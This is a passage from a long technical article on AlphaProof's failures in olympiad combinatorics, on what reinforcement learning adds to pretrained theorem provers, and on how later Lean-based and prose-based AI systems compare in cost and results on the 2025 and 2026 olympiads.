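    IsLeast {k : ℕ | ∃ s : Strategy, ∀ m : Monsters,
      s.winsWithin k m} 3 := by
  sorry
```

`IsLeast` means that 3 belongs to the set in braces and that no smaller number does. The set contains each number *k* for which some strategy *s* wins within *k* attempts against every placement *m*. If the statement fixed the placement before the strategy, Turbo could pick a strategy to suit it and win on the first attempt by walking down the empty column, so the answer would be 1.

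The definitions behind these lines took some thought. Myers represents the monsters as a function that assigns a column to each middle row and never uses a column twice, which captures both rules about them. An attempt is a complete planned path from top to bottom, and its result is the first monster on that path, or `none` if there isn't one. A strategy takes the earlier results and returns the next path. It doesn't need a separate list of safe cells, because it determined the earlier paths and the results show how far Turbo got along each.

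### Problem 3: a sequence that counts its own terms

Problem 3 concerns an infinite sequence of positive whole numbers. The first few can be anything. After that, each term is the number of times the previous term has appeared so far. Starting from a single 2, for example, the sequence runs

2, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 1, 3, 2, 4, 1, 4, 2, 5, 1, 5, 2, 6, …

The sixth term is 3 because the fifth term is 2, and 2 has appeared three times by then. The task is to prove that the terms in odd positions or those in even positions eventually repeat in a cycle. In this example the odd positions alternate between 2 and 1, while the numbers in the even positions keep growing.

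The proof in Chen's notes first shows that the sequence eventually alternates between small numbers, each of which appears infinitely often, and large ones. The next small number depends only on the latest one and on the differences between how often each small number has appeared. Those differences stay within fixed limits, so only finitely many combinations are possible. One of them must occur again, and from then on the small numbers repeat.

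### Why simulation is not a proof

A computer can play Turbo's game thousands of times. After the 2024 announcement, Andy Jiang asked on the Lean forum why experiments like this had not given AlphaProof an advantage in combinatorics. Wieser replied that simulating a game can suggest a strategy, but proves that it works only if the simulation covers everything the opponent could do. A board with six rows and five columns has 120 possible placements of the four monsters, and a program can check a strategy against all of them. The full board has 2023! placements, a number with more than 5,800 digits, which is too many for a program to check individually.

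Small boards do suggest the right answer, which is 3 for every small board with at least four rows. But checking the board with six rows doesn't prove the answer for the one with seven. Random tests on the full board are even weaker evidence, because the placements that Chen uses to rule out other strategies put the monsters along diagonals, and a random sample would almost never include such a placement.

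Gemini's candidate answers included the correct one, 3, but AlphaProof didn't find an argument that covers every placement.

### Awkward statements and missing tools

Awkward statements may not have been the main obstacle, since AlphaProof also failed on Problem 3, a combinatorics problem that Myers noted on the forum is easy to state. Nearly every contestant failed on it too, however. Geometry was harder to state in Lean than combinatorics. Myers (2025), in *IMO 2024 shortlist statments*, explains that he left geometry out of his Lean versions of the shortlist because Mathlib lacked too many of the definitions it needed.

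A lack of suitable tools in Mathlib better explains the failure on Problem 5. If so, even someone who already knows the solution would have to do a lot of groundwork, and Myers did. He completed a Lean proof in November 2024, now published as the Lean community's *IMO 2024 Q5*. It follows the official solution but also proves facts that a reader of that solution would take for granted, such as that a path from the top row to the bottom visits every row, and that when a path first reaches a row, the cell directly above is also on the path.

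Symmetry also takes work to formalize. Chen assumes "WLOG" (without loss of generality) that the monster is at the left end, and the reader can imagine the mirror image. Myers had to define the mirror images of cells, monster placements and paths, then prove that the first monster on a mirrored path is the mirror image of the first monster on the original. The staircase is defined by a formula in which, counting from zero, the *i*th cell is in row (*i* + 1)/2 and column *i*/2 + 1, with both divisions rounded down and an exception for the last cell. The proof also relied on two pending changes to Mathlib, and a third change from the same work had just been merged.

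### Too little practice

AlphaProof's benchmark results are weak across combinatorics, which a shortage of good practice problems would explain. There probably was a shortage, since AlphaProof's translator seems to have been far less reliable in combinatorics than in algebra or number theory. Human solutions in Lean are also unevenly distributed across subjects. Reservoir's *IMOSLLean4*, a collection of solved problems from Olympiad shortlists, covers mainly algebra and number theory, with some combinatorics.

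Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) added only about seven percentage points in Olympiad combinatorics, even with the largest compute budget, which was less than it added in Putnam linear algebra. This suggests that AlphaProof lacked more than practice in combinatorics.

AlphaProof may have failed on these problems because the variants were poor practice. In Problem 5, a prover could settle a variant with a tiny board by checking every placement, and it could settle a variant that allows 2023 attempts by trying each column in turn. Both variants are easier than the original, but neither proof uses anything like the staircase.

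### Long proofs

Myers's proof of Problem 5 was longer than any other Olympiad proof then in Mathlib's archive or Compfiles. By 1 December 2024 he had also finished a proof of Problem 3, which was even longer. The Lean community's *IMO 2024 Q3* contains about 80 separately stated theorems, only two of which correspond to numbered lemmas in the official solution. Many of the others are bookkeeping, such as establishing how far along the sequence the alternation begins.

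AlphaProof's failure on Problem 3 seems to have more to do with the structure of the proof than its length. Its own proof of Problem 6 was also very long, but it was a case analysis, so AlphaProof could finish each case separately. Myers's proof of Problem 3 is a long chain of results that build on one another, and it depends on definitions that the problem doesn't supply. It takes *k* to be the largest number that appears infinitely often and *l* to be the largest that appears more than *k* times. Numbers up to *k* are small, numbers above *l* are big, and any in between are medium. Introducing *k* and *l* brings no visible progress until many lemmas later, so little would lead a step-by-step search to try it.

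### Finding the idea

The remaining explanation is that combinatorics problems depend less on standard techniques. Kevin Buzzard argued on the forum that a small, well-defined list of techniques is enough to solve every Olympiad problem. His claim is more plausible for functional equations, where contestants routinely substitute particular values, than for Turbo's game, where they have to work out from scratch how the game behaves.

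If this is right, a system that doesn't have to use Lean should struggle too. The 2025 blog review of AlphaProof's contest proofs offers some informal evidence. The review reports that language models working in ordinary language, with no need to write definitions or use Mathlib, made no progress on Problem 5 even when they had the answer and only needed to find the strategy. On Problem 2, by contrast, a short hint was enough for one of them.

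AlphaProof may have failed the combinatorics problems because a prover has to invent more in them before it can tell whether it is on the right track. The key to Problem 2, which AlphaProof found, was the number *ab* + 1. That expression is only a few characters long, and a prover can start testing it immediately. A strategy for Turbo has to specify a path for every possible set of earlier results. If it fails for even one placement, the claim that it always works is false, and Lean's check doesn't measure how close the strategy came. "It needs a new idea" is a risky explanation for the failures, because one can say it about any problem that a system fails to solve, and AlphaProof did find the idea that Problem 2 needed.

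AlphaProof probably failed on Problem 5 mainly because it didn't find the key idea, though the lack of tools would have made the proof hard even with that idea. One could test this by giving AlphaProof the strategy without Myers's supporting lemmas, and then the lemmas without the strategy. If the strategy helped more, the difficulty was mostly in finding it. The failure on Problem 3 is less surprising, because very few people could solve that problem either.

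### Later systems

The day after Google DeepMind's announcement, Luca Sartori suggested on the forum that Problems 3 and 5 might be much easier for a system that could take some steps in ordinary language and formalize them later. Later systems worked in ordinary language, but the first prominent claim to have solved Problem 5 involved less formal checking than it seemed to.

Drori and colleagues built a system that turns a combinatorics problem into a computer game. It uses simulation and reinforcement learning to find good ways to play, and language models then write a proof using the results. They report a complete proof of Problem 5, which a mathematician experienced in assessing Olympiad solutions judged correct. They also describe Lean as a perfect verifier, but the Lean code printed in the paper for Problems 3 and 5 contains only the statements, with `sorry` in place of the proofs.

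In a Lean forum discussion of *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning* opened by Opt (2025), Myers pointed out that the statement of Problem 5 is also wrong. It fixes the monsters' placement before the strategy, and its test for success ignores the monsters. A straight walk down any column therefore counts as a win, so any number of attempts is enough. The statement requires the answer to be the greatest such number instead of the least, but no greatest number exists, so no answer could make the statement true.

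The case for this solution therefore rests on the mathematician's judgment of the written proof. Drori and colleagues also claim gold-medal performance, but they reach it by adding their seven points to the 28 that Google DeepMind's systems had earned. Myers objected that one can't combine the results of completely separate AI systems this way. The paper's other main result in combinatorics, a rise from three to seven correct on nine problems, counts answers rather than proofs. Drori and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't handle some problems that depend on finding an invariant, a quantity that stays the same throughout a process.

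Stronger formal evidence came from the 2025 Olympiad. *Aristotle* (2025) reports that Harmonic's system proved five of the six problems in Lean, starting from statements people had translated by hand. One of the five was to determine when each player in a two-player game has a winning strategy, so Lean provers could by then handle at least some problems about strategies. Aristotle's proofs contain many lemmas that it translated into Lean itself, which is close to what Sartori had suggested.

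The exception was Problem 6, a combinatorics problem. It asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and each column. The other AI systems that reached the gold-medal standard missed it too. One of them, a version of Gemini, wrote its proofs in ordinary language, so the difficulty of writing Lean can't explain its failure. But Problem 6 was widely considered the hardest on the paper, so the failures don't show that combinatorics was harder for these systems than equally difficult problems in other subjects.

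By 2026, long proofs and missing definitions were no longer serious obstacles. *MechGeo* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol wrote a 569-line Lean proof of a geometry problem from that year's Olympiad in about 82 minutes. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude then took eleven days to complete Buzzard's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, writing about 14 million lines of verified Lean. Buzzard had expected the project to require many new definitions. Neither result tests Olympiad combinatorics, but a prover that can do this much groundwork would have little trouble formalizing the board, paths and mirror images in Turbo's game.

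## What reinforcement learning added to pretraining

AlphaProof's network trained on 300 billion tokens of text and code before it attempted any proofs, so its contest results don't show how much of its skill came from pretraining and how much from practice in Lean. The pretraining data sets the limit on what such a system can ever do if reinforcement learning only brings out existing ability, but not if it can add to that ability.

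### What "learned" could mean

The most modest claim is that reinforcement learning made existing abilities more reliable. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged for a large *k*, it has only reduced the number of attempts the model needs to find solutions it could already produce.

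A stronger claim is that reinforcement learning taught the network to combine known techniques in new ways. A proof would support this claim if the pretrained network assigned a fairly high probability to each step but could not find the whole proof in any practical number of attempts.

The strongest claim for reinforcement learning is that it produced techniques absent from human data. Supporting that claim would require a proof step to which the pretrained network assigned almost no probability, and a search of the training data that found no equivalent step, even in different notation.

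Greater reliability at each step can let a network find new combinations of steps. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the network picks the right one 30 per cent of the time at each step. It will complete the proof about once in 29 billion attempts. If training raises the figure to 90 per cent without teaching the network any new steps, it will succeed about once in eight attempts.

### The case that AlphaProof learned something new

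The case rests on four observations, each of which is broadly true but supports it less than it seems to. AlphaProof saw few human proofs in Lean, practised on problems without solutions, writes proofs that do not look human, and solved problems that search with fixed network parameters had not.

AlphaProof saw few human proofs in Lean, but its pretraining data could easily have included thousands of Olympiad solutions in ordinary language, and a technique learned there would only need translating. Mathlib also supplies much mathematics that the network never has to learn. One of the proofs that Hubert and colleagues printed, for a 1996 Putnam problem, shows how this works. Two circles have radii 1 and 3, and their centres are 10 apart. The task is to find all midpoints of segments with one end on each circle. The answer is the ring of points from 1 to 2 units from the midpoint of the two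 centres.

The harder half is to show that every point *M* in the ring is such a midpoint. If one end of the segment is a point *X* on the small circle, the other end must be 2*M* − *X*. Let *r* be the distance from *M* to the centre of the ring. AlphaProof picked two opposite positions for *X*, which put the other end at distances 2*r* − 1 and 2*r* + 1 from the large circle's centre. Since *r* is between 1 and 2, the first distance is at most 3 and the second is at least 3. For some position of *X* between these two, the distance is therefore exactly 3, and the other end lies on the large circle. This step uses the fact that a circle is connected, meaning all in one piece. Volunteers had already added that theorem to Mathlib, and AlphaProof's contribution was to choose it and find where to apply it.

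People had chosen the practice problems, which came without solutions. In the forum discussion that Wieser opened, Andy Jiang contrasted this with a system in "the true alphazero spirit", which would receive only Lean's existing code and an instruction to prove theorems. Jiang thought that starting from competition problems was probably easier but less likely to generalize. Even without solutions, contest problems provide a hint, because their authors knew that they had fairly short proofs by elementary methods. The pretraining data may also have contained solutions to some of the practice problems.

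The strange style of AlphaProof's proofs shows that training moved the network away from human writing. Some of the expressions in them are probably absent from human data, but these are only notation. The proof for Problem 2, which has the oddest opening of the contest proofs, relies on the standard idea. A better candidate for something new is the roundabout way AlphaProof gave squares to `nlinarith` as hints in the 2020 inequality. If no human Lean code does this, AlphaProof found a new technique for using Lean, though not one for proving inequalities.

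The comparison with fixed parameters sets test-time reinforcement learning against a longer search, both starting from the network that had finished its main training. The two used unequal amounts of computation, but even a fair comparison would measure only what practice on variants added, not what the main training had added to pretraining.

A more basic objection is Kevin Buzzard's view that Olympiad problems need only a small, well-defined list of techniques. He pointed out that they never require calculus or group theory. If he is right, no Olympiad result could support the strongest claim, because every technique would already be in human data. Buzzard admitted that this made him hard to satisfy, since he could say that a machine had already seen the proof of any known theorem it proved, or the techniques for any new contest problem it solved.

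Will Sawin answered by citing a website that then listed 573 open research problems, some easy enough that people frequently solved them. Sawin wrote that known techniques might be enough for some, but that working out which techniques suit which problem would itself be an achievement. The same is true of Olympiad problems. A list of 50 techniques allows more than 15 billion sequences of six, without counting the choices of what to apply them to. A short list of techniques therefore counts strongly against the claim of new techniques but does little to counter the claim of new combinations.

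### Controlled studies on other models

To tell new combinations from greater reliability, researchers have to compare a trained model with the one it started from. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this for mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one experiment they took Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model, trained it on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The reward depended only on the final answer:

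| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single attempt but reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. Given many attempts at the 30 problems of a 2024 American contest, the original model solved 23, while a version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among those 23.

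Some of these successes could be lucky guesses, since a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the contest problems that the models rarely got right. The original model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems the researchers could judge clearly, and the trained model for four of six, so guessing alone does not explain the result.

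The usual training method makes this outcome likely. In *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, a model writes a group of answers to one problem and each receives a reward *r*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then adjusts the probability of each answer in proportion to

(*r* − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If every answer is wrong, *r* and the average are both zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that these are the problems a model would have to learn from to extend its abilities.

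Formal provers avoid the guessing problem because Lean checks the whole proof. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which writes whole proofs, on about 9,600 theorems and tested it on 200 others. After standard GRPO training, the prover did much better than the original with up to 16 attempts, but worse with hundreds. The researchers found that training usually made common correct proofs more likely, but almost never did so for the rarest ones.

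To remedy this, they reduced the reward for the most probable correct proof in each group by a quarter, and for the least probable by almost nothing. They also took more training steps on each batch and kept the model closer to its starting point. With these changes and a larger training set, the prover solved 88.8 per cent of the held-out theorems in 128 attempts, compared with 83.1 per cent for the starting model, so narrowing is not inevitable. However, earlier provers had already proved the training theorems, so this is an improvement on one starting model and not on what provers in general could do.

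The starting model in that experiment had already had supervised training on Lean proofs. In *Leanabell-Prover*, Zhang and colleagues list miniF2F scores for all three stages of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5:

| Attempts per problem | Pretrained | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | not listed | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| 128 | 29.7% | 50.4% | 51.6% |
| 3,200 | 39.2% | 53.3% | 54.9% |
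| 6,400 | 42.2% | not listed | not listed |

Here the advantage from reinforcement learning is small but persists up to 3,200 attempts. Supervised training accounts for most of the improvement. The pretrained model does worse with 6,400 attempts than the supervised model does with 32, though it was still improving. The stages are also less distinct than their names suggest. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 drew on expert iteration, which trains a model on proofs it has found itself. This is close to what AlphaProof's reinforcement learning does.

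Burton (2026), in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, drew the much stronger conclusion that reinforcement learning had created the same prover's ability to prove theorems. The pretrained version proved none of miniF2F's 244 test problems in 64 attempts each, while the version with reinforcement learning proved 42. But this comparison skips the supervised stage, and in Zhang and colleagues' table the pretrained version scores 29.7 per cent with twice as many attempts. Burton's pretrained model mostly wrote `sorry` or repeated the statement. Pretrained models often need worked examples in the prompt to answer in the right form, so a score of zero can reflect the prompt as well as the model.

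In Burton's other experiment, the trained prover solved no more problems in 64 attempts than in 32, but it solved 60 when Burton supplied a varied set of hints, mostly opening tactics such as `intro` or `simp`. The hints brought out an ability that the prover already had but wasn't using. With 16 attempts, nearly all the net gain came from theorems that other provers solved routinely. The hints didn't help it solve any of the 117 theorems that those provers had failed on.

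### When training did extend a model's abilities

The clearest case of real expansion comes from programming. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a small programming language based on Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game about sorting robots. The language was new, so no model could have seen programs in it. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on 742 puzzles of one type and tested it on 100 others.

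Before training, the model failed all 12,800 attempts at the test puzzles, 128 for each puzzle, so its average success rate was probably below one in 4,000. Rewarding only complete solutions didn't help, because there were none to reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. This helped only partly, and they switched back to rewarding complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, the model still solved fewer than 1 per cent of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose abruptly, and it eventually solved all the test puzzles.

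This goes well beyond reliability, at least for any practical number of attempts. It may even count as a new technique, since the game's original solutions existed only as images on old websites. The new skill had limits, though. On a separate set of programming tasks about bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and combinations of skills they had practised separately, but did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of idea.

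Cai and colleagues also report that training expanded the range of problems models could solve, but with help from a stronger model. They used 256 attempts per problem to identify problems just within a model's reach and just beyond it. The stronger model wrote solutions to ten of each, and the original model trained on these before ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the original models, averaged over five models. Ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. The result shows that reinforcement learning can build on new ideas, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can find them, since the stronger model's solutions may have supplied them.

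Several features of AlphaProof's main training might have helped it avoid the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found. The training ran for a million steps on tens of millions of statements, compared with 450 steps on 2,000 problems in their experiment. Yue and colleagues suggest that models may need repeated interaction with an environment to discover new strategies, and AlphaProof receives a new proof state from Lean after every tactic. Its scheduler spends little time on statements that AlphaProof can already prove reliably. The practice problems also vary widely in difficulty, which can substitute for partial credit because easier theorems reward some of the steps that harder ones need.

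These are reasons to expect expansion, but they don't measure it. The most relevant measurement on a formal prover is still Polu and colleagues' 2022 experiment with inequalities, in which search proved a few of the hardest ones with training and none without it.

### The comparison that would settle it

The decisive test of what reinforcement learning added to AlphaProof would be to take the network after pretraining and fine-tuning on Mathlib, but before any reinforcement learning, and run the same tree search on the same problems with the same computation as the trained network. The trained network solved 44.8 per cent of past Olympiad algebra problems with two TPU-minutes each. If the earlier network could match this with 12 TPU-hours per problem, reinforcement learning would have been equivalent to a 360-fold increase in search, a large gain in reliability. If the earlier network levelled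 off far below 44.8 per cent however long it searched, reinforcement learning would have made new proofs possible.

The experiment would need to handle value estimates carefully. The earlier network would have learned its estimates only from Mathlib, and giving it the trained network's estimates would include part of what that network learned through reinforcement learning. Running both networks with and without value estimates would show how much the estimates affect the comparison.

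Google DeepMind could separate new combinations from new techniques with a less demanding measurement, by calculating the probability that the earlier network gave to each tactic in the proofs AlphaProof found. If every tactic in a proof had a reasonable probability but their product was tiny, AlphaProof had found a new combination. If the network gave almost no probability to an essential tactic, that tactic might be a new technique. Someone would then have to check that it was not a familiar idea in unusual notation, which could also explain the low probability.

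Hubert and colleagues' supplementary tables give solve rates only for the network after its main training. Neither the tables, the forum discussions, nor the accounts by Krywko and Lemmata report a run of the pretrained network alone. The published evidence is therefore consistent with both greater reliability and new combinations, but it doesn't show how much each contributed. The contest proofs contain no convincing example of a new mathematical technique.

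### Why the result depends on a checker

AlphaProof uses the results of Lean's checks at every stage, from testing a single tactic to choosing the next problem. Because nobody has to read the proofs, AlphaProof can learn even though almost all its attempts fail.

A less accurate checker would do the most damage on hard problems. Suppose a checker accepts every correct solution and 1 per cent of the wrong ones. If 30 per cent of a model's attempts are correct, about 98 per cent of the accepted solutions will be correct. If only one attempt in 1,000 is correct, that figure falls to 9 per cent, and the model will train mostly on mistakes. A fairly good checker can therefore make a model more reliable at what it already does, but extending the model's abilities depends on rare successes, which wrongly accepted solutions can easily outnumber.

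Many tasks have a partial checker. Comparing a final answer with the correct one misses some faulty reasoning, and software tests catch only the errors they cover. Lean can also check the individual steps of a failed proof. Kim and Yun note that existing methods for training a model to grade steps need large datasets of steps already labeled right or wrong, whereas Lean labels them automatically.

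AlphaProof's success is weak evidence that the same method would work on tasks whose answers a program can't check. One option for such tasks is to turn part of the task into something a program can check, as AlphaProof's designers did by translating problems into Lean, though this leaves the translation unchecked. Another is to train a model on a stronger model's solutions. Yue and colleagues found that this can extend a model's abilities in a way that ordinary reinforcement learning did not, but it requires a stronger model that can already do the task.

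Buzzard remarked that number theorists prove theorems that help explain how things fit together, rather than competing on benchmarks. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but it can't measure how much the theorem explains. If a model produced a good explanation once in 1,000 attempts, and a judge wrongly accepted just one in every 1,000 bad explanations, about half the training data would still be bad.

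## Formal proof search and reasoning in ordinary language

AlphaProof takes a Lean statement and produces a Lean proof, which Lean's kernel checks. A language model that reasons in ordinary language is given the same problem text as a contestant and writes its proof in prose, which a person or another model then has to judge.

Most systems that write Lean in 2026 combine formal proof search with reasoning in ordinary language. A general-purpose model plans in words, writes Lean, and uses the error messages to correct it.

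### The 2025 Olympiad

At the 2025 Olympiad, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI worked in ordinary language. Each solved Problems 1 to 5 and scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), 67 of the 630 contestants won gold medals.

Google DeepMind used a version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which the model explores several lines of reasoning in parallel and can combine them. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, explain that the company trained the model further with reinforcement learning on reasoning and theorem-proving data, and gave it a collection of good solutions and some general tips on Olympiad problems. Like AlphaProof, the method included reinforcement learning, but it did not use Lean.

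The IMO's coordinators marked Gemini's solutions by the same criteria as the students'. They did not examine the model, so the evidence that it kept to the 4.5-hour limit comes from Google's own account. OpenAI said its model also worked in two sessions of 4.5 hours, without the internet or other tools. OpenAI had not entered officially. Former IMO medallists marked its model's solutions, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). In a blog note on *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Willison cites OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had declined to take part in a Lean version of the contest.

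Other companies did use Lean:

| System | Problem statements | Proofs | Checked by | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think | original | prose | IMO coordinators | 5 |
| OpenAI's model | original | prose | former IMO medallists | 5 |
| Harmonic's Aristotle | translated by people | Lean | Lean | 5 |
| ByteDance's Seed-Prover | translated for the model | Lean | Lean | 4 |

Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports four proofs by Seed-Prover, a silver-medal result. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a Google DeepMind collection of research problems in Lean, credits both Lean systems with the equivalent of gold. Seed-Prover would have needed a fifth proof for gold, and it probably finished that proof after the contest.

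Aristotle and the two prose systems each solved every problem except Problem 6, so the choice between Lean and prose made little difference to the best systems' results on this exam.

### The 2026 Olympiad

The next contest took place in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July 2026. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026). The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said it allowed no human intervention and that the IMO's organizers graded its solutions.

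Only seven of the 666 contestants had perfect scores. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) gives a gold threshold of 29 points and shows that Problems 3 and 6, the last of each day, were hard. One British student solved both, and the other five scored zero or one on each.

AFP also reports that Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four other AI systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that all four scored 42. This informal test carries less weight than official marking.

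Lean systems also solved the whole exam. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) list full sets of Lean proofs from several systems in *h1*, including Axiom Math's AxiomProver. Their program, h1, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to solve all six problems for about $8 per problem, starting from Lean statements that Axiom had prepared. The exam included geometry, for which Google DeepMind had needed a separate program and formal language two years earlier.

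### Cost and speed

AlphaProof was far more expensive. Kripner and Straka put its reinforcement learning at 80,000 TPU-days and the translation of its practice problems at another 100,000. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, prices 27.5 TPU-hours at about $60, or $2.18 an hour. At that rate, the training and translation would cost about $9 million, and 500 TPU-days of test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) on a single problem would cost about $26,000.

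That is roughly 3,000 times h1's cost for each 2026 problem. The ratio is only a rough guide because the problems and chips were different. The $8 also leaves out the cost of training GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI spreads over every use of the model.

On the same 100 problems from Formal Conjectures, h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive open model, matched AlphaProof's 50 proofs with a spending limit of about 30 cents per problem. AlphaProof used only tree search in this comparison, without TTRL.

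Lean provers have also become much faster, though they are not always fast enough for an exam. In December 2025 an official proctor gave Axiom that year's Putnam competition problems as each session began. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that AxiomProver solved all 12 in Lean, eight before the exam ended. Harder problems take much longer. One of h1's successful attempts ran for 95 hours.

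A proof in ordinary language is quicker to write than a formal one, but a person has to check it. Google DeepMind applied an ordinary-language system to Erdős problems, a large collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. Experts graded 200 candidate solutions, and only 13 (6.5 per cent) were "meaningfully correct", according to *LeanMarathon* (2026). Checking a proof of an open problem is also harder than marking an olympiad answer, because there is no official solution to compare it with.

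### Coverage and certainty

A model can write prose about any branch of mathematics, but a Lean prover needs a Lean definition of every object in the problem. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that their system did best in areas such as combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization, where Mathlib is well developed. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures have had to write 251 files of definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacked.

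Lean can catch mistakes that experts miss. While formalizing a published proof in group theory, engineers at Axiom Math found counterexamples to a claim that the proof relied on. The theorem still holds because other proofs of it are valid, and the company published a new proof that Lean had checked.

A Lean proof establishes only the formal statement, which may differ from the intended one. Moalla and colleagues' system disproved a Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture that had left out a hypothesis. Grigori Perelman had proved the actual conjecture in the early 2000s. An audit of the 100 Formal Conjectures problems found that at least 14 did not match their sources, although only three of those were weaker than intended.

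### Did language models make AlphaProof obsolete?

The evidence is mixed on whether formal proof search was unnecessary. By 2025 a general-purpose model could beat AlphaProof's Olympiad score without Lean, which suggests that it was, but the results on those 100 Formal Conjectures problems are less clear. Half of the problems are research results with known proofs, and most of the rest are simpler statements that test the definitions.

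| System | One Lean proof, no feedback | With feedback from Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 73% (h1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.6% | 78% (h1) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26.5% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.7% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.6% | 68% |
| AlphaProof, tree search only | not applicable | 48.7% |

Every general-purpose model did worse than AlphaProof without feedback from Lean and better with it. Some of the gain comes from extra computation, since a model that can respond to errors also gets many more tries. Even so, by 2026 AlphaProof's small specialised network was no longer competitive, though its use of Lean for constant feedback had become standard.

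The program h1 shows how simple the rest of the system can be. It has no search tree, and the model chooses its own plan. The model edits a Lean file, and after every edit Lean returns the errors and the remaining goals. The model can also search Mathlib or test a fragment of a proof. When it submits the file, a separate checker compares the result with the original statement. If the checker rejects it, a model summarises the progress and the failed ideas, and work continues from that summary.

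Frequent feedback seems to matter a great deal. Moalla and colleagues compared h1, which makes small edits, with AxProverBase, which rewrites the whole proof after each round of errors. Using the same Gemini model and a limit of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems and AxProverBase solved 18. Many of AxProverBase's proofs failed because they imported a library file that does not exist, so the size of the edits was not the only difference. The result still fits AlphaProof's design, which also relies on frequent feedback.

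Some hybrids use a separate model to plan in ordinary language. Numina-Lean-Agent, an open-source system, can consult a second model that writes and criticizes proofs in prose. It solved four of the 12 Putnam problems from 2025 without this second model, and all 12 with it and a third model. The extra models may have helped simply because they were strong at mathematics. GPT-5.2 later solved all 12 in h1 on its own, so a separate planner was not essential.

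### AlphaProof as a lemma prover

Google DeepMind has since built AlphaProof into a larger system, AlphaProof Nexus. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a *proof sketch*, a Lean file in which some lemmas still have `sorry` in place of a proof. It can send those lemmas to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. Because checking an unfinished sketch in Lean doesn't show how promising it is, a cheaper Gemini model compares and ranks the sketches. The system then spends more effort on the highly rated ones.

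Tsoukalas and colleagues illustrate this with Erdős problem 125. Let *A* be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and *B* the numbers with the same property in base 4. The problem is whether the sums of a number from *A* and a number from *B* make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to *N*, for every large enough *N*. Gemini guessed that the answer was no and wrote a proof sketch with four lemmas. AlphaProof proved three but not the main one. Gemini then broke that lemma into smaller steps, including one about powers of 3 and 4 that lie close together, and AlphaProof proved everything that remained.

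The full system solved nine of the 353 Erdős problems it tried, at a few hundred dollars per success. Two of the nine had been open since 1970. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Its failed attempts often moved the entire difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem. Others relied on supposedly known results that did not exist. A reader might have accepted such a citation in prose, but the Lean sketch still contained `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof.

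AlphaProof's contribution was modest. Its tree search alone solved none of the nine Erdős problems. Gemini with Lean but without AlphaProof solved all nine, although it cost more on the hardest. In a closer study of six of the problems, adding AlphaProof made two cheaper to solve and made little difference to the other four. The full system, which also ranked sketches, cost between a half and a fifth as much as Gemini with Lean on two problems but about twice as much on the rest. Tsoukalas and colleagues had chosen the full system before the simpler one became competitive, and they expect the full system's remaining advantage to shrink.

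Later results support that expectation, with one exception. On five of the Erdős problems, h1 succeeded in 82.5 per cent of attempts at an average of $121 per success, while the full Nexus system succeeded in 76 per cent at $317. Both used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The exception is problem 125, where all 16 of h1's attempts ended when Lean timed out.

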